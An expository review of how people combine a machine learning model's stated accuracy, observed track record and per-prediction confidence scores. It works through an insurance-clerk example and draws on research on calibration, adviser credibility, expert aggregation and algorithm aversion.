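# How people weigh different kinds of performance information about a machine learning model

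## The kinds of performance information a model comes with

A machine learning model is a program that learns patterns from past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Many people now make decisions with the help of such a model, accepting or overruling its predictions. To help them choose, the model usually comes with information about how good it is. This may include an accuracy figure from the developer's tests, a track record the user has observed over time, and an estimate beside each new prediction of how likely it is to be correct. How people weigh these measures matters most when the measures conflict.

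Suppose an insurance clerk uses a model that classifies claims as honest or fraudulent. The developer told the clerk the model is 90% accurate. The clerk has since learned the outcomes of 20 claims, and the model was right on 11. For a new claim, the model predicts "fraudulent" with confidence 0.85. How likely should the clerk think it is that this prediction is right?

The 90% and the 0.85 need not conflict, since a model that is right on 90% of claims overall can have a lower chance of being right on some of them. The 11 out of 20 is harder to reconcile with the rest. If the model had a 90% chance of being right on each claim the clerk sees, it would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20, so bad luck is a poor explanation. More probably, the clerk's claims differ from those in the developer's test or the 20 are an unrepresentative sample, but the clerk can't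 tell which from the screen.

### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence

*Stated accuracy* is the share of correct predictions a model made on test data, as reported to the user before use. In a typical case, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, told participants that the researchers had evaluated the model on a large data set and that its predictions were correct for 60% of the people in it (90% for other participants). *Observed accuracy* is the share of correct predictions in the cases the user has seen the model handle, which is 55% for the clerk. Both are forms of *aggregate accuracy*, which is any accuracy figure computed over many cases.

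A *confidence score* is the model's own estimate of the chance that a given prediction is correct. It is the most common *local accuracy estimate*, an estimate of how likely the model is to be right on one case or on similar cases.

| Signal | What it measures | Cases behind it | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated accuracy | Share correct on test data | Often hundreds or thousands | Usually the developer | The test data may be unlike the present cases |
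| Observed accuracy | Share correct in the user's own experience | As many as the user has seen, often few | The user, or software that keeps the tally | A short record swings widely by chance |
| Confidence score | Chance that one prediction is correct | The case at hand | The model | With poor calibration, 0.85 does not mean 85% |

The European Commission's *Article 15*, from the EU's AI Act, will require developers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to include any foreseeable circumstances that may change the expected accuracy.

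In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease. Among the 252 studies that reported accuracy, the median for each study's best model was 95.3%. Only 20 of the 264 studies had tested a model on data from a different site, cohort or dataset. In eight of ten within-study comparisons, performance was lower on this outside data than on the study's own data.

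The fall is often small. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six studies of scan-reading models with both kinds of test. The median loss was about 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without the condition. But one of the six models, which detects neck fractures, did much worse on older trauma patients. It still caught 86% of the fractures, but the share of uninjured patients it correctly cleared dropped from 94% to 70%. That study was small and had a high risk of bias in how it selected patients, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful. Still, a user who knows only the headline figure can't tell whether a model will lose a point or two or twenty.

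Observed accuracy avoids the problem of test data from elsewhere because it uses the user's own cases, but there are few of them. If the model gets 11 of 20 claims right, a standard 95% interval for its accuracy on such claims runs from about 34% to 74%, and the clerk would need roughly 80 cases to halve the interval's width. The record may also be unrepresentative, because a clerk learns the truth mostly about claims that somebody investigated, and those may be harder than the rest.

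A confidence score applies to the exact case in question, which no aggregate figure does. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that overall accuracy gives broad guidance but does not show a user which individual predictions to rely on. However, Rechkemmer and Yin note that a confidence score is only the model's estimate, and that the raw scores models produce are often poorly calibrated. The most relevant signal may well be the least reliable one, and it's not obvious in advance whether relevance or reliability should matter more.

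### Accuracy on cases like this one

A model's accuracy can also be measured on groups of claims within the test set, and it can differ from group to group. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), participants labelled 30 items (reviews, satellite images or birds) with help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. Ten of the items came from two groups on which the AI did much worse, and for those ten some participants also saw its accuracy on that type of item. Someone who knows that a model is poor on blurry photographs knows something they couldn't learn from its overall accuracy or from seeing it do well on sharp ones.

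The narrowest group can contain too few people to give a reliable estimate. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) give the example of a life insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer looks at past customers who resemble Alice and counts how many died. If they must resemble her in every respect, the group is empty. Each requirement the insurer drops makes the group larger but less like Alice. Roth and Tolbert trace the usual rule of thumb, to use the most specific group with reliable data, to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949.

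Simple arithmetic can suggest how many claims of one kind are needed for a reliable accuracy figure. A model might be known to be right on 90% of all claims, but actually be right on only 80% of one kind. Using the overall figure for that kind is always off by 10 points, a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. The model's success rate on a sample of *n* claims of that kind is correct on average but varies from sample to sample, with an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*. The two errors are equal at *n* = 16. With fewer than 16 such claims on record, the clerk will do better on average with the overall figure, even though it is wrong for this kind of claim. *SureMap* (2024), a paper on measuring accuracy group by group, notes that using the overall average for every group is biased unless the groups are all alike, but has much lower variance, which can make it the better choice when samples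 are small.

Performance figures for small subgroups can be very uncertain. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used three test sets to check a model that grades the narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound scans. For White patients, with 100 or more scans in each set, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each grade of disease) was 73.6%, with an uncertainty interval from 62.7% to 83.8%. For Black patients it was 62.7%, but each set held only four or five of their scans. Their result varied from 33.3% in one set to 83.3% in another, and the interval ran from 0 to 100%. The 11-point gap could therefore reflect a serious failing of the model or just chance. The problem gets worse when subgroups combine several attributes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive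 multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, found that statistical tests lost power sharply as subgroups became more specific.

Reichenbach's rule also doesn't help when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. The clerk's new claim might be for water damage and come from a long-standing customer. The model is right on 70% of water-damage claims and 95% of claims from long-standing customers. If the company has hardly any claims that fit both descriptions, it can't get a reliable figure for that narrower group, and counting alone can't settle which of the two figures applies.

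### Calibration and sensitivity

A confidence score describes a single case rather than a group, but nobody can check it on a single case. If a model labels a claim fraudulent with a confidence of 0.85, that score is compatible with the claim being fraudulent or legitimate. To check the score, someone has to collect many predictions with about the same score and count how many were correct. The check therefore still relies on a group, in this case one defined by the model's own scores.

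A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence scores match its results, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. Over many cases, a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a user who has both figures can compare them. If the clerk's 20 earlier predictions all carried scores near 0.85, about 17 of them should have been right. If only 11 were, that would suggest the model is overconfident on these claims.

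*Sensitivity* is how well confidence scores separate a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones, regardless of the scores' average level. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which Steyvers and Peters (2025) define in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

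A model can be well calibrated without being sensitive, or the reverse. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 predictions and gets 80 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no sensitivity because its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. A user who already knew the model's accuracy would learn nothing more from the scores.

Conversely, a model's confidence can be badly calibrated but perfectly sensitive, meaning that it fully separates correct responses from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 100% confidence on every correct response and 99% on every wrong one. If 60 of 100 predictions are correct, average confidence is 99.6% but accuracy is only 60%, and anyone who takes the confidence scores at face value will accept all 40 mistakes. A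 user who has worked out the pattern could reject every prediction marked 99%, which would remove all the mistakes and keep all the correct predictions.

The two faults also differ in how easily a developer can repair them. Li and Steyvers explain that recalibration, which corrects the scores after training, can often bring them into line with results. Improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training, because sensitivity depends on whether the model ranks its correct predictions above its wrong ones.

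Real models tend to fall somewhere in between. Steyvers and Peters report that the confidence scores of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, so they helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were clearly too high. The quality of a score depends heavily on how it was obtained. A researcher can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers or ask the model how sure it is, and a user who sees only "Confidence 0.85" on a screen can't tell which method was used. Steyvers and Peters report that the first method generally separates right answers from wrong ones better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to put their confidence into words are mostly overconfident.

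### Belief, reliance and reported trust

Experiments on how people use these signals can measure at least three things that are all called "trust". *Belief in a prediction* is how likely the participant thinks the model is to be correct, given as a number after each case. *Reliance* is what the participant does with the prediction. *Reported trust* is how much the participant says they trust the model, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10 at the end of a session.

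Reliance is usually measured in two ways. The first is the share of the user's final decisions that agree with the model. The second, the *switch fraction*, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the model's answer. Suppose the clerk makes a first guess on 20 claims before seeing the model's answers, and 12 of the guesses match. The clerk then switches to the model's answer on 2 of the other 8. The clerk's final decisions agree with the model on 14 of 20 claims, or 70%, but 12 of those 14 matched before the clerk saw the model's answers. The switch fraction is 2 of 8, or 25%.

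One of these measures can change without another changing, and for good reason. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold. If the clerk's threshold is 60%, a higher confidence score that raises belief from 57% to 64% changes the clerk's decision, but one that raises it from 70% to 77% does not. Cabrera and colleagues found that participants who saw how the AI did on its weak groups tended to rely on it more for the remaining items. Their ratings of trust in it did not change significantly, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

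By 2022, a fair amount of research had examined each signal alone, but almost none had examined how people use several at once. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose experiment showed people all three, wrote that they knew of "no experimental studies or theoretical models" of how humans interpret multiple kinds of performance information about a machine learning model, especially when some of it concerns single predictions and some concerns the model as a whole. The closest work they could cite was on how investors read a sequence of performance figures for stocks and how decision-makers combine forecasts from several experts, neither of which involved machine learning models.

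## What studies of investors, advisers and expert panels found

The work on investors that Rechkemmer and Yin cited is Pinsker's *Primacy or recency?* (2011), which deals with how companies release good or bad news, either one item at a time or several at once. Pinsker ran three experiments on how people respond to a long series of such disclosures, the first two with undergraduates and the third with nonprofessional investors. Every condition in all three experiments showed a *recency effect*, meaning that later items counted for more than earlier ones. In the experiments with 40 items, the effect was significantly larger when participants got the items one by one than all together.

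Pinsker explains this result by suggesting that nonprofessional investors can actively seek information, which keeps their attention from fading. The opposite result could have been expected from such a long series, because readers who tire take in the first items better than the last.

Short documents produce the effect too. *We tracked how investors read company reports and here's how they're misled*, an article in The Conversation, describes a study in which 66 nonprofessional investors read a fictitious mining company's management report that mixed good and bad news. They put more emphasis on the last item, and more often ranked the company's performance higher if that item was positive. Agranov and Reshidi (2026), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, found a similar effect in a more abstract task, where people estimated a probability from two pieces of evidence. Individual estimates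 clustered around the answer a person would reach by ignoring the first piece when the pieces came in sequence, but not when both came at once.

The closest equivalent for a model is stated accuracy followed by observed accuracy, which people see one case at a time, the sequential format in which Pinsker found the most recency. Recency could also affect how people judge the observed record itself. Suppose the clerk's model was right on 8 of the first 10 claims and 3 of the last 10. A clerk prone to recency would think less of it than of a model that was right on 3 and then 8, though both were right on 11 of 20. This is a mistake if the order is arbitrary, but it can be reasonable otherwise, because a recent run of errors may mean that the claims have changed.

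### Confident advisers and accurate ones

Research on advisers offers two rival ideas about confidence. One is the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is more accurate and knowledgeable. Price and Stone named it in 2004, after an experiment with two advisers who forecast whether stocks would go up or down. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two always agreed on the direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one gave probabilities 15 points more extreme, such as 80% instead of 65%. Participants saw the results and still preferred the more extreme adviser.

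The *calibration hypothesis* holds that confidence helps an adviser only when it is warranted, so a confident adviser who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility than a hesitant one. The first evidence came from studies of witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error hurt witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a case from this work about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

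Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, explain such reversals by proposing that people presume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they can compare an informant's confidence with the facts. In their two experiments, participants chose between two opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they found credible. Making this comparison seems to take some mental maturity. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

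"Calibration" has a looser meaning here than in machine learning. Tenney and colleagues define it as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", which is closer to sensitivity.

Sah and colleagues tested the two ideas against each other. Their 184 participants, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of the head and shoulders, with prizes for good answers. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers gave an average confidence level of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each one, and the adviser was either right every time or off by two to four ranges every time.

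Afterwards participants rated the adviser on six qualities, such as competence and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score. Confident advisers scored higher than less confident ones when both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower when both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Overconfidence reduced an adviser's credibility, as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

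Sah and colleagues also measured how much participants relied on the advice. They divided the distance a participant's estimate moved after the advice by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 171 has moved 21 of 30 pounds, or 70% of the way. Over the first five photographs, participants moved 85% of the way towards accurate advisers and 50% towards inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved, although overconfidence lowered the trust they reported.

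A second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied how easily people could check the adviser. After each photograph, one group learned whether the adviser had been right, and another got no feedback. A third group could buy the feedback for one lottery ticket, half the maximum a participant could earn per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility score, confident vs unconfident adviser | Movement towards the advice, confident vs unconfident adviser |
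| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 3.40 vs 3.62 (not significant) | 72% vs 63% (not significant) |
| None | 3.54 vs 3.20 | 93% vs 60% |
| One lottery ticket | No significant difference | 77% vs 54% |

Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not the advice was right. They were more cautious when rating advisers than when following them. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but moved about equally far toward the adviser's answer in both cases (89% and 84%).

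When participants had to pay for feedback, they bought it only about 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever paid, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way toward a confident adviser's answer and 42% of the way toward an unconfident one's. Among buyers, the figures were 67% and 68%. Participants chose whether to buy, so the feedback may not have caused this difference between buyers and non-buyers. Declining to pay didn't clearly leave participants better off, because feedback on the first photograph cost one ticket and could inform their answers to four more, each worth up to two tickets.

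Price and Stone's participants also had free feedback, but they still preferred the bolder adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those participants had little incentive to pay attention, and that the overconfident adviser may not have been overconfident enough for them to notice. The format may also matter, because 80% looks like a better forecast than 65% whenever a stock rises, and an adviser who is right 18 times in 24 benefits from this most of the time. A model that labels claims with a confidence of 0.80 when 0.65 would be justified is more like that stock forecaster than like an adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. I therefore expect people to penalize mild overconfidence in a model much less.

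### Several experts at once

*Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) presents a mathematical model of how confident people are in a forecast they have combined from several experts, and tests it in two experiments. In the model, a decision-maker receives probability forecasts of one event from equally good experts. The model's central claim is that the decision-maker becomes less confident in the combined forecast as its perceived variance rises, that is, as it looks more uncertain.

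Confidence should therefore depend on the number of experts, the total number of cues (pieces of evidence), the fraction of the cues each expert has, the overlap in what they know and the range of their opinions. The textbook formula for the variance of an average shows how the number of experts and their overlap combine. If *J* experts each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*J* − 1)ρ] / *J*. For three experts with unrelated errors, that is a third of σ². If they share much of their evidence and ρ is 0.5, it is two thirds of σ², so the three are equivalent to only one and a half independent experts.

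The experiments supported the model's main predictions, which were about the situations in which people would be more or less confident, not their exact level of confidence. *Confidence in Aggregation of Opinions from Multiple Sources* (Budescu, 2010) reviews these two experiments and two later ones, and describes people as combining sources by simple averaging, though the weights need not be equal. In the later two, reported in *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* (Budescu, Rantilla and colleagues, 2003), some advisers had more evidence or a better forecasting record than others, and both differences affected how much weight participants gave them.

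The clerk could treat all three numbers like opinions about the same claim. The plain average of 90%, 55% and 85% is about 77%, but the wide spread should leave the clerk unsure of it. Numbers of 78%, 77% and 75% have the same average but should inspire much more confidence. If the clerk weights each number by the evidence behind it, stated accuracy counts for more than it does in the plain average, since it usually rests on far more cases than the clerk's 20.

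The later experiments also come closest to pairing stated accuracy with a confidence score, because the advisers gave their forecasts as probabilities and differed in past accuracy. If the result carries over to machine learning models, a confidence score should influence people more when the model's stated accuracy is higher.

### Written odds and experienced outcomes

Psychologists have studied repeated gambles in which people can read the odds and also see what each choice pays. These gambles closely parallel judging a model by both its stated and its observed accuracy.

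Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) concluded in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description* that people neglect a description of their options once they get feedback, however complex the choice. Two computer models of learning could account for the decisions using only the observed outcomes.

Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, questioned that conclusion because the description had matched the outcomes, which would have made any influence it had on choices hard to detect. They therefore gave some people false descriptions. In their first experiment, with 172 participants, most people chose 100 times between a button that always paid 2 points and a risky one that paid either 5 points or nothing. After each choice they saw what both buttons had paid.

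When the risky button paid out 80% of the time, people chose it on 94% of trials with a truthful label, 85% with no label and 70% with a false label of 20%. When it paid out only 20% of the time, they chose it on 24% of trials with a truthful label, 21% with no label and 40% with a false label of 80%. The false labels still affected choices in the last 20 trials.

In two further experiments, with 240 people in all, false labels could push choices away from 50% as well as towards it. This suggests that people given conflicting information were not just choosing more at random, which would also have moved both figures towards 50%. But when one button was far better than the other, the false label had no lasting effect.

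Another 240 people then faced a risky button that paid 4 points half the time, so it was worth the same on average as the safe one. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues varied how inaccurate the label was.

| Label on the risky button (true rate 50%) | Risky choices in the last 20 trials |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (truthful) | 48% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |
| No label | 50% |

The less plausible labels had less influence. The 1% and 25% labels clearly differed in influence, but the difference between the 75% and 99% labels could easily be due to chance.

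To estimate how much weight people gave the description, the researchers modelled the value of each button as *w* × (described value) + (1 − *w*) × (experienced value). With a constant weight, the best fit was *w* = 0.23. The model fitted the data better when *w* started at 1 and fell as outcomes contradicted the description. In that version, *w* settled between 0.15 and 0.30, so people still gave the description some weight, but less than their own experience.

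Whether that is too little weight depends on how good the description is. In the first experiment, every ten outcomes from the 80% button included exactly eight rewards. Eight rewards in ten trials are 4,096 times as likely at a true rate of 80% as at 20%, so the false label deserved almost no weight after ten trials, but it still affected choices after 80 trials. The instructions may explain part of this. Participants were told that the frequency of rewards could differ from the stated one but that ideally the two should match, which gave them some reason to expect rewards to return to the stated rate. However, they were also told to judge each button by its actual rewards, which should have reduced the label's influence.

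A description can also include events that people haven't experienced. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues contrast these gambles with an earlier experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack, in which a description did change behaviour. That description mentioned a 1-in-1,000 event that participants rarely or never saw. A developer's figure for rare kinds of fraud might influence the clerk in the same way.

The weight people give a description also depends on how quickly they can learn for themselves. In three experiments, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018, *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*) found that truthful descriptions had little influence in simple tasks and more in moderately complex ones. Their influence fell again in very complex tasks, where a concise description was no longer possible. A model's accuracy can be stated concisely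 as a percentage but is slow to learn from a record of right and wrong answers, so people may give stated accuracy a weight above 0.23.

### Predictions for a model

| Research | Nearest signals | What it predicts for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | Stated accuracy, then observed accuracy | Observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy, and recent cases outweigh early ones |
| Confidence heuristic | Confidence score, with no record or one that is costly to check | Users rely more on predictions with high scores and check them less |
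| Calibration hypothesis | Confidence score and observed accuracy | After a poor record, high scores lower reported trust |
| Averaging of experts | All three | Belief falls between the signals, nearer to those with more evidence or a better record, and disagreement makes users less sure |
| Description and experience | Stated and observed accuracy | Stated accuracy keeps a reduced weight, which shrinks further if the record makes it implausible |

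The predictions mostly agree that higher stated accuracy and higher confidence scores should both increase reliance when a user has not yet seen any outcomes. The predictions differ once the user has seen some.

If people weight sources by the amount of evidence behind them, the clerk should rely mostly on the 90%. Recency and the gambling experiments suggest the clerk would rely more on the 11 out of 20. A clerk who gave the 90% a weight of 0.23 and the 11 out of 20 the rest would put the model's accuracy at about 63%, though that weight comes from choices between gambles and may not apply to estimates of a percentage.

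The gambling results differ from what we would expect if people averaged a model's stated and observed accuracy with fixed weights. If a model has been right on half the cases a user has seen, raising its stated accuracy from 75% to 99% would raise that average. In the experiment, the 99% label increased risky choices no more than the 75% label did, and perhaps less.

The predictions differ most for a high confidence score that follows a poor record. The clerk sees the score last before deciding, so a strong recency effect would make it outweigh both accuracy figures. Under equal averaging, it gets a third of the weight, and a score of 0.85 instead of 0.60 raises the clerk's belief by about 8 points. Sah and colleagues' results with free feedback suggest that the higher score would hardly change what the clerk does, and that the clerk would report trusting the model less because it gave high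 confidence scores to claims it got wrong.

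## Why findings about people do not settle the question for models

The research on investors, advisers and gambles may not settle how people weigh a model's performance figures, because reading those figures may differ from judging a person or a button. There are five reasons to think so. Some follow from what the numbers are and need no experiment, while others are guesses about psychology with uneven evidence.

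### Two numbers from one system

Averaging three experts' opinions helps because their errors partly cancel. Combining a model's accuracy with its confidence score doesn't have this benefit, because both come from one system. If the model is calibrated, its overall accuracy is the average of its confidence scores, so the accuracy adds no information about a particular claim beyond that claim's score.

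Suppose a calibrated model gives 60 of 100 claims a confidence of 0.95 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.60. It should get 57 of the 60 right and 24 of the 40, for an accuracy of 81%. A clerk who averages that 81% with a score of 0.60 gets about 70%, and so expects 28 correct predictions among the 40 claims, four too many. Averaging also makes the clerk expect four too few correct predictions among the claims at 0.95. The accuracy figure is useful for checking the scores' calibration, but not as separate evidence about an individual claim.

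The difference is certain because it follows from arithmetic, but it concerns what people should do, and they may still average the two numbers, as Budescu's participants averaged their experts' estimates. The difference also applies only to panels, because a single human adviser's record and stated confidence come from one source too. The calibration hypothesis could therefore still hold for models.

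### An adviser's confidence and a computed score

A person who claims to be 95% sure risks their reputation if they are wrong. Advisers can exaggerate to win a client or hedge to avoid blame, and listeners know this. A model's confidence score comes from a calculation, and users may read it as just an estimate. If so, they might follow a high score less eagerly than they would follow a confident person's advice, and resent it less if it turns out to be wrong.

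That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. People attributed less responsibility for outcomes to the artificial agents, and less capacity to act intentionally. If the penalty for overconfidence is a form of blame, it should be milder for a model. But Tenney and colleagues explain the penalty by a presumption that confidence is valid, not by blame, and a clerk could drop that presumption about a score as easily as about a witness.

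People usually become less confident as a task gets harder, but Colombatto and Fleming (2026) note in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* that some models become more confident. A clerk who expects a model's confidence score to fall on hard claims would misread the scores of such a model.

### Test results on hundreds of cases

Few doctors or brokers can say what share of several hundred test cases they got right, so people have little practice weighing an adviser's test results against other signs of quality. The adviser in Sah and colleagues' study had no record beyond what participants saw for themselves. It's plausible that people treat a model's stated accuracy differently from anything they know about a person.

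The closest test gives this idea little support. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answers. The researchers described both kinds of source in the same words, saying that the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing them.

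Participants changed their answers more often when the source was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn report that people switched most for a well-tested analyst, but that among the less tested sources they switched more for the AI. This crossover must be small, because a large one would have made the effect of the better description clearly greater for the analyst. In the regressions, that description raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst, a similarly small effect for both. However, the description contained no accuracy figure, so participants had no percentage, such as 90%, to compare with a record of 11 out of 20.

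### One prediction or a whole population

In Pinsker's study, investors read up to 40 disclosures about one company, and a panel's forecasts all concern one event. The clerk's three numbers look similar because they are all percentages, but they describe different things: the claims in the developer's test, the last 20 claims, and the claim on the screen.

That difference is real, but its effect on people is mostly conjecture. One of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments does show that people use an algorithm's overall record when judging its individual decisions. Its 57 participants first watched two algorithms look for a faint pattern in noisy images. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second phase, both were right 65% of the time, and participants guessed how confident each algorithm was in each choice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their guesses averaged 58.9 for the algorithm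 that had done better at first and 55.1 for the other.

An algorithm's record changed how people saw its individual decisions even after the two algorithms had become equally good. But these participants saw no confidence scores. When a score is shown, people don't have to guess the algorithm's confidence, so the record can only affect how much they believe the score.

### What people expect of machines

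There is much more evidence on whether people bring different expectations to machines. The classic study is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some participants in four of the experiments saw how accurate the model's forecasts had been, some saw how accurate the human's had been, some saw both and some saw neither.

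The model did better than the humans in every experiment, and in the airline task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both sets of results. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the people least likely to choose it.

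Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. If so, a score of 11 out of 20 would reduce confidence in a model more than in a colleague. But in four of the five experiments the human was the participant, and people may have other reasons to trust themselves. Only the last experiment used another person's forecasts, and the contrast in confidence was weaker there. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.30 among participants who had seen neither set of results and 2.86 among those who had seen the model's results. The equivalent figures for the other person were 3.11 and 2.79. Participants were still more forgiving of the person, since confidence in the person dropped less despite larger errors, but drops of 0.44 and 0.32 are not far apart.

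Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm appreciation*. Across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and forecasting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

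The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw it make mistakes. The kind of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all other settings. For example, a clerk might accept a model's assessment of whether an invoice is forged but resist its assessment of whether a grieving claimant is lying.

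Expectations also affect how confident a machine seems. In most of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, participants watched a person and a machine make a series of choices and guessed how confident each was. The same rules generated the behaviour of both, so any difference in the guesses came from what participants believed about the two.

| What the person and machine did | Participants | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
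| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found a faint pattern (robot, human-like speed) | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Found a faint pattern (robot, machine-like speed) | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Found a faint pattern ("computer algorithm", no picture of it) | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Compared the populations of two countries | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Named the emotion on a face | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 (not significant) |

The gap was widest when people began watching the machine and then narrowed. In a further experiment, 52 participants got advice from both an algorithm and a person. When the advice contradicted their first choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high for the algorithm as for the person. Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap largely to a belief that machines are more accurate at such tasks. This explanation fits the result for emotions, where people may not hold that belief, and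 the effect of the 79% and 54% records. Because participants again saw no score, the findings show how people judge a model's confidence when it is hidden from them, rather than how they weigh it when they can see it.

Other recent comparisons favour people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated their trust in comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. The average rating was 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 for those with an AI label, and 2.71 for those with no label. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, so the human label raised trust and the AI label did not lower it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert's label than when it carried none. Neither experiment tested what happens when people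 also know how accurate the source is.

A general preference for people or machines wouldn't by itself change how much each signal counts. A clerk who trusts all models a little less might still respond just as strongly to a higher score. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that expectations also affect how much weight people give to performance information. Among participants with above-average trust in AI, an algorithm described as well tested changed substantially more answers than one described as less tested. The description mattered less to the other participants. People who distrust AI may therefore discount evidence about its performance along with its advice. But this is a correlation, and people who trust AI probably differ from others in other ways, such as how closely they read the instructions.

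### Habits that may carry over

However, some of the older findings did not depend on a human source. In Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' gambles, the description was a label on a button, so participants had no speaker whose reputation, sincerity or boastfulness they could consider. If people favour what they have seen over what they have read when they judge a button, they may well do the same with a model. Rechkemmer and Yin's results suggest this, since observed accuracy had a larger effect than confidence on most of their measures. Recency effects could also apply to models, because they seem to depend on how people take in a series of items and not on who produced them.

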